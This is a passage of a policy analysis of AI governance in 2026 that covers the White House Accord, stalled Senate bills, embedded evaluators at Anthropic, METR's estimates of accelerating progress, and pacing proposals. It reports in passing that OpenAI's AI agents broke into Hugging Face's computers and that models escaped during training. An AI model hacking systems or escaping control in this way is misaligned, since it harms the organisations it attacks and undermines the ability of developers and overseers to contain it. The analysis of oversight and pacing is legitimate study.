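Critics with different politics objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, wrote that the rulebook won't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described a "de facto licensing regime" taking shape in secret. Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. But this doesn't explain why the public can't know which models the plan covers or whether a company has submitted one.

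Trump ordered officials to write the plan on 1 June, so the July warnings can't have prompted it. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the next day, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Anthropic's decision, eight weeks before the order, to restrict Claude Mythos Preview is a more plausible influence, because it gave officials an example of a model that its own developer considered too dangerous to sell freely. The government also had some experience, because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation was already testing some companies' models, as ABC News notes.

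### Congress in September

Congress learned of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay about two months before the election. Berkowitz reported that, within days, members were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session to deal with AI. Senators had several proposals to choose from.

| Senators | What they proposed | What happened before the election |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders, independent | Force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal | No date for a vote |
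| John Kennedy, Republican | An AI "kill switch" | No date for a vote |
| Josh Hawley, Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, Democrat | An AI safety bill | They pressed congressional leaders for a vote |
| Negotiators including Ted Cruz, Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, Democrat | A duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws | Talks reached a standstill |
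| Mark Warner, Democrat | An AI safety bill | A Republican objection blocked it |

Sanders's proposal is the closest to what Coxon and Soares wanted. A ban would apply to every American developer, so no company would have to stop alone, but it would not bind developers in China. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect the Sanders, Kennedy or Hawley proposals to advance.

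The negotiators' draft had a better chance. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would create a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others, and let the federal government block a model. Neither California's SB 53 nor the Illinois audit law gives anyone that power. But the draft would also override state AI laws, potentially including those two. The public would give up existing rules for a power that a reluctant administration might never use.

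The talks stalled within three weeks. On 10 September senators expected to introduce the bill as early as the following week (Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By the next day they were disagreeing again about how far it should go (Gold (2026), *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated, and that a committee could now take up the bill only in the "lame duck" session, between the election and the start of the new Congress in January (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

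Congress was paying attention to AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes panic over AI bringing the two parties together. Senators also had drafts ready, but they lacked agreement and the time to reach it. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Democrats generally wanted stricter rules than Republicans, but that both parties were also divided internally. The president also opposed legislation, and had called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China.

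Johnson also justified doing without a law by telling reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI, and that consensus was elusive. Detailed AI rules do go out of date quickly, but this is a better argument for giving an agency flexible powers, as the Senate draft would have done, than for having no law.

Warner tried to pass his AI safety bill anyway, but a Republican objected. The Senate did pass two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

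### A hotline with China

President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, when the two governments were considering a proposal for a hotline to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company's computers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack, and a prompt call could prevent retaliation.

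But a government can only warn others about incidents it knows of. In July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own models four days after Hugging Face disclosed it, so American officials could not have explained it to anyone before then. A hotline also does not slow development in either country.

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit made progress, but that Trump afterwards rejected calls for the US and China to work together on AI safety. That leaves little prospect for now of the joint slowdown that both Amodei and Lifland consider necessary for democracies to gain much time.

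### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch, but their companies did not sign. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

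The Accord is one page long. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of controls that developers of frontier models should establish. The last column of the table lists what the companies can still decide for themselves.

| Layer | What the company should do | What it can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways | How much risk is too much |
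| Internal checking | Have a team check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | How quickly to fix them |
| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Which auditor to use, and whether to publish the findings |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from all three and ensure that problems are fixed | Whether to stop work on a model |

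The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

The Accord has no deadlines or penalties, as Stan (2026) points out in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The Accord also doesn't let an auditor or the government stop a release. A board committee could order a stop, but boards already had that authority. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the results private. The Illinois audit law is stricter about publication.

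Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and expected the companies to police each other, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026). Companies have some reason to expose their competitors' failures, but they can't easily find out what happens inside rival companies. They may also prefer to keep quiet if they have similar problems, as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all did that summer.

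How much the Accord changes depends on the company. OpenAI already had a board committee on safety and had let METR and Redwood Research investigate its models. Musk's company, which got an F from the Future of Life Institute's panel in July, would have to do much more to honor the Accord it signed. Outside audits could be new for nearly all the companies, since the panel had found no reports of independently reviewed safety tests.

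On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that people at OpenAI had raised security concerns months before the attack on Hugging Face and that the company had dismissed them. The Accord's second layer is meant for this kind of failure, and it might help if the checking team has enough authority to be heard. Brockman signed during OpenAI's September training halt. OpenAI resumed training two days later under its own rules, and the Accord gave no one else a say in that decision.

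### Who wrote it

Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the pledge to the state dinner for Xi the week before, where Zuckerberg sat next to Johnson. Zuckerberg later discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives. Five people gave Politico largely the same account, and two added that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

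The Accord includes a weak form of the first step in Amodei's plan, outside evaluators, but omits the second, joint limits on speed. One reason may be that Zuckerberg was not among the four leaders who had called for a slower pace on 12 September. Sacks had accused the companies of seeking burdensome regulation that would shut out competitors. Companies instead shaped the rules to be light, which is also a kind of regulatory capture.

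Zuckerberg and Amodei, who signed the Accord, both called it "a start", and its text leaves open turning the measures into law. Sacks, who did not sign it, treated it as the end of the matter, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Accord may make it easier for Congress to postpone a law, but it didn't cause the Senate talks to fail, since Everett and Gold had already reported the standstill that morning.

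Penalties may come from the courts instead. A class action against OpenAI alleges that the Hugging Face attack broke California's computer fraud law, and that the models' autonomy is no defense for the company. Duball reports the case in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, along with a warning in Anthropic's draft prospectus that its products could bring "significant and unpredictable legal claims". If a court accepted the plaintiffs' argument, developers would have a stronger financial reason to contain their agents than anything in the Accord gives them.

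On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice-President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The June order had already let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to vet. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, had argued in August that vetting belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", but Trump chose an intelligence official to lead the new force.

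### The Paris Call

Ten companies and six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It is voluntary, like the Accord.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the Call. Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Call. Neither the United States nor China joined the Call in Paris, so it lacks the support of the two governments best placed to enforce it.

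### The midterms and public opinion

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November and take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Democratic-led committees will be able to subpoena documents without passing a law or getting the president's signature. A subpoena could force a company to reveal internal warnings like those the *New York Times* described at OpenAI.

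Berkowitz had written in September that legislators saw "points to be won by cracking down" on AI. The election result is weak evidence that they were right, because a party can win this heavily for many reasons unrelated to AI. It also doesn't guarantee a law, since Trump would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

Opinion polls are of limited use here because half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, well before the new warnings, according to Pew.

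That figure can't show whether the events of September changed anyone's mind. To find out, pollsters would need to ask similar samples the same question about catastrophic risk before and after Coxon's resignation. Judging by the campaign, candidates seem to have thought that talking about jobs and electricity bills would win more votes than talking about extinction.

### The UN's one-year deadline

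On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, November 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Altman had attended a Security Council meeting on AI two months earlier, and AI executives had described the dangers of their own models in speeches at the UN.

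Guterres had supported an international AI agency in 2023, and his new proposal is more urgent because it has a date. But his term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue it. Trump's refusal to work with China also makes a framework that includes both countries unlikely within the year.

### How much the warnings changed

The warnings probably mattered more to the Accord than to any other step governments took. Trump signed it 17 days after Amodei's essay, and there is no sign of a draft from before the essay. However, its passage on hacking responds to what AI agents had done over the summer and does not mention extinction. The calls for a slower pace probably helped bring the executives to the White House, but the problem they addressed came from the summer's incidents, and Zuckerberg chose most of the remedy.

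The case is weaker for Congress. Sanders was pushing for his ban by 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. The bipartisan Senate bill was almost ready two days after the resignation, and senators can hardly have negotiated it in that time. It is harder to rule out that the employees' statement and the July attack helped start the Senate talks. The warnings made the subject more urgent but didn't settle the disagreements. At the UN, the September speeches may have added pressure to a project Guterres had been pursuing for three years.

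Companies had more direct influence over the White House than in 2023, when the administration negotiated the commitments with them. The table compares what the US government asked for in 2023 and 2026.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First signers of the White House promises | Seven companies | Six companies |
| Checking by outsiders | Red teams before release, but no agreed auditor | An independent auditor for controls during training and use |
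| Publication | Reports on models' abilities and limits | No duty to publish audits; the vetting plan is secret |
| Government review | Testing by agreement with the developer | Up to 30 days before release, also by agreement |
| Binding federal rules that followed | Developers had to report very large models and share safety test results, until January 2025 | None by the end of November |

The government asked for more in 2026 than in 2023 in that the Accord covers training as well as finished products, which matters because the worst incidents had happened before release. But it did less to make the commitments binding. In July 2023 the Biden-Harris Administration presented its voluntary commitments as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation, and the order followed within about three months. Trump signed the Accord while opposing legislation.

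In late 2026, the main binding rules on frontier developers were California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, both passed before Amodei, Altman and the employees called for a slower pace. The Senate draft would let the federal government block a model, but it would also override state laws. If it returns in the new Congress with that override, California might no longer be able to require companies to follow their own safety policies.

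## September to December 2026: what companies changed on their own and how much delay it buys

Between September and early December 2026, Anthropic brought outside evaluators into its offices, postponed training its next model, and adopted a trial rule requiring a 14-day wait before new models help build later ones. No law required these steps. OpenAI, which had already stopped some training after its models escaped, proposed that all developers agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become.

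### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about whether a company's monitoring covers everything its staff do with a model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the summer's incidents support the argument.

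Anthropic's first partner was the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), dated 18 September, puts Accenture's AI business, Faculty, in charge of attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and that it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fees, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has little to gain from alarming them.

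The arrangement with METR is closer to what Amodei had promised in September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced it on 15 October and also named SecureBio as an evaluator. Six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, although it could when METR reviewed its misalignment report. It can still require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

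METR had started work before Amodei made his promise. Between 12 August and 29 October it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

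This access showed that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. The private version of its August report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions and adds that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The numerical difference is small, but the public report would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was.

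Anthropic's redactions still keep outsiders from checking most of METR's reasoning, although METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British and Irish business, replied a week later that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

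Anthropic has a fair reason for some of this secrecy, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would make it harder to slow down. But the same reason could justify withholding almost anything a competitor would like to know, and Anthropic itself decides how broadly to apply it.

Access also has limited value without good methods. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's study of GPT-2 and is now chief policy officer at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators need expertise suited to the system they assess, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people are discussing how to verify safety claims before companies have made any that are precise enough to verify. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models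 to do well on them.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when deciding what to train. METR's main power is to publish. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

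Evaluators learn a lot by talking to company staff. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved such conversations. The Associated Press (October 2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was the job.

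Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may have good reasons to brief an evaluator and still share something the company's rules protect, and an outsider who hasn't read the messages can't tell whether that happened here. In a letter, the three also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. This could happen whoever is right about the dismissals, because employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. A company that wants its evaluators well informed could write down in advance what staff may discuss with them without asking permission.

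### How much faster AI was advancing

Amodei argues for slowing down partly on the grounds that progress has sped up. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, drawing on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

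When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain.

On 22 November, OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict text they have not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. The usual measure is the loss, L. The model assigns a probability to each small piece of text that actually comes next, and L is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. Perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

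METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown. This doesn't mean that the models' usefulness grew seven times faster. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who published the loss record, says one weakness of the measure is that it is far removed from practical tests of ability.

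The models released in November also fit an acceleration. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI, November 2026, *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*). At the earlier rate of about 14 points a year, that gain would have taken about four months, but GPT-6 Astra was only about two months old. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days. Two models are a small sample, however. Epoch AI (November 2026) also found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task from its own work.

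Progress therefore very likely sped up in 2026, though estimates of how much vary widely because they measure different things. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company made about as much progress in one year as previously took two, so a delay of a few weeks would offset only a small part of the speedup.

### A late training run and a 14-day wait

Amodei announced on 30 November, in his second essay on pacing, that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

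Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had led to the November delay. OpenAI's stops in August and September, by contrast, followed break-ins by its own models. Cotra notes that Anthropic had already slowed some of its reinforcement learning by late September, but that too came after a run of incidents. The November delay is the better example of unilateral restraint because Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong with the model.

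Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about how much the gap meant. One asked whether it was part of a normal cycle, in which Anthropic had finished pre-training some models and was using its chips for post-training. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false statement this public. A third pointed out that the essay describes other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Outsiders can't easily rule out the first reader's suspicion, but METR's staff at Anthropic could probably find out whether the company had really planned a training run for November.

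Anthropic's second measure is an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Safety researchers could use the model during the wait, and the rule doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from selling it.

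With a waiting period, nobody has to decide whether a model is dangerous, which was a problem for the company policies of 2023 to 2025. An evaluator would need to know when training ended and which models the researchers had used since. People could still argue about both, because developers can keep adjusting a model in small steps after the main training, and some research makes models safer and more capable at once. But these are questions of fact about the company's own records, and they are much easier to answer than whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

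### Five principles for a law

Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as first steps towards five principles he wants Congress to adopt. The table compares these principles with what Anthropic was doing by early December. It is based partly on Lifland, who quotes the proposals at length.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Publishing a Risk Report every three to six months |
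| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or by organisations they license | Working with outside testers it had chosen itself |
| Embedded evaluators | Access for them at every frontier company | Hosting six METR employees |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help improve later ones, which an agency could lengthen | Trying a wait of 14 days |
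| Pacing | No training or release of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match | Delaying one training run by at least six weeks |

Amodei also wants the government to be able to stop a company from releasing a model, or from training or using one internally, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland expects disputes over these judgements but agrees, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

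Two of Amodei's other positions address criticism from September. He opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, as the Senate draft would have done. He also writes that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued, so Sacks's charge that AI companies want an approval process in place of liability doesn't fit this proposal. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks "very small".

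Amodei still rejects a pause. He says he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise goes further than the appendix to Anthropic's policy because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But he doesn't say what evidence would change the company's view, so outsiders can't tell when the promise should take effect.

### A ceiling on intelligence

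A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

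They suggest perplexity as one measure of progress, and think the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Until somebody fills these gaps, OpenAI can carry on training as planned without breaking its word. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) compares the news to a satirical headline, since Altman runs one of the companies that could slow down. OpenAI answers that cautious developers will fall behind unless others follow the same rules.

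A limit based on perplexity would at least be numerical. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for the next few months. They would welcome it but prefer other methods, partly because developers could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. Pachocki himself concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses advances made after pre-training. The second weakness could be serious, because a company held back in pre-training could put more effort into reinforcement learning.

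Under the proposals in both essays, a company could continue once it had shown that its safeguards were good enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work less well than expected, even if the driver knows where the edge is. Westover also thinks nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Under heavy commercial pressure, companies might go on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". This is quite believable, given Anthropic's difficulties in judging whether its models had crossed its own thresholds. A fixed waiting period is less exposed to the problem, because a company can't end it early by arguing that the model is safe.

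### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate these delays with its computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much such a period would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
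| One training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
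| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A six-week delay gains less than three days because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. They still have the current model to help them, they can use the chips for experiments, and they can use whatever they discover in November and December in the January training run. They lose only the extra help the next model would have given them during those six weeks.

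Suppose the next model would make research 5% faster than the current one does. Getting it 42 days late would set researchers back by 5% of 42 days' work, or about two days. If the next model instead doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set them back by about three weeks. The delay therefore matters more as models get better at AI research. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low.

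The 14-day wait causes more delay because it applies to every new model, not just one. Gould and Bostock explain that its effect is still modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. But the gap between the newest model and one from two weeks earlier grows as models improve faster, which helps explain why the same wait delays the later milestones by more than the first.

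These figures are very uncertain. Lifland's are medians from wide ranges, and they depend on how much AI speeds up research, which METR found hard to measure even with access to Anthropic's internal data. Gould and Bostock's results don't independently confirm his, since they come from the same model. The estimate for a 60-to-90-day wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. If only Anthropic waits, a rival may reach the milestones first.

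Even on these assumptions, the measures fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 60-day wait per model delays superintelligence by about a third of a year. That is 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, down from 2.6 for a 14-day wait. If that ratio kept falling, a full year's delay would require waiting more than 170 days per model.

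Lifland would prefer a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, which would slow the research as well as the models it produces. He still values Anthropic's trial as practice, because a company that has worked out how to keep a new model away from its capability researchers for two weeks should find it easier to do so for three months.

### The other developers

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI agreed to outside audits when they signed the White House Accord, but it has no provision for slowing down. Lotz mentions training delays only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Hassabis of Google DeepMind called a slower pace the right direction in September, but none of the three companies announced a delay. That is weak evidence about what they did, because a company can postpone a training run without telling anyone.

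No Chinese developer signed the Accord. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which leaves little room for the year or two of delay he wants unless China slows down too. He thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills to do this, including one on chip security.

### What restraint costs a company with shareholders

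OpenAI says its September halt came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company's lead were three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of it.

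This figure and the AI Futures Project's estimate of two to three days measure different losses. Customers may get the next product six weeks late even if the research behind it has hardly slowed. The delay therefore costs Anthropic's shareholders a lot relative to the time it gives everyone else. A waiting period looks better because it gives more time and lets Anthropic keep selling its newest model while its own capability researchers wait.

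The cost of delaying a model also depends on a company's finances. Anthropic had been profitable for two quarters by September, and its existing models keep earning money while it delays the next one. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion on an adjusted basis in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion (The Next Web, November 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). A company losing that much depends on investors to fund its research, and they may be less patient if its rivals release better models first.

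Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. That gives Amodei some legal room to put safety first. But Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public, and its legal status doesn't oblige investors to buy them.

A company can also earn back some of the money it loses through restraint. Like Karnofsky, Amodei thinks responsible practices attract recruits and push competitors to adopt them, and he thinks they sometimes attract customers too. If he is right, part of the cost of a delay is an investment in the company's reputation. He concedes that this strategy also works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz therefore doubts that Anthropic needs to race for first place, since its progress also pushes others to go faster.
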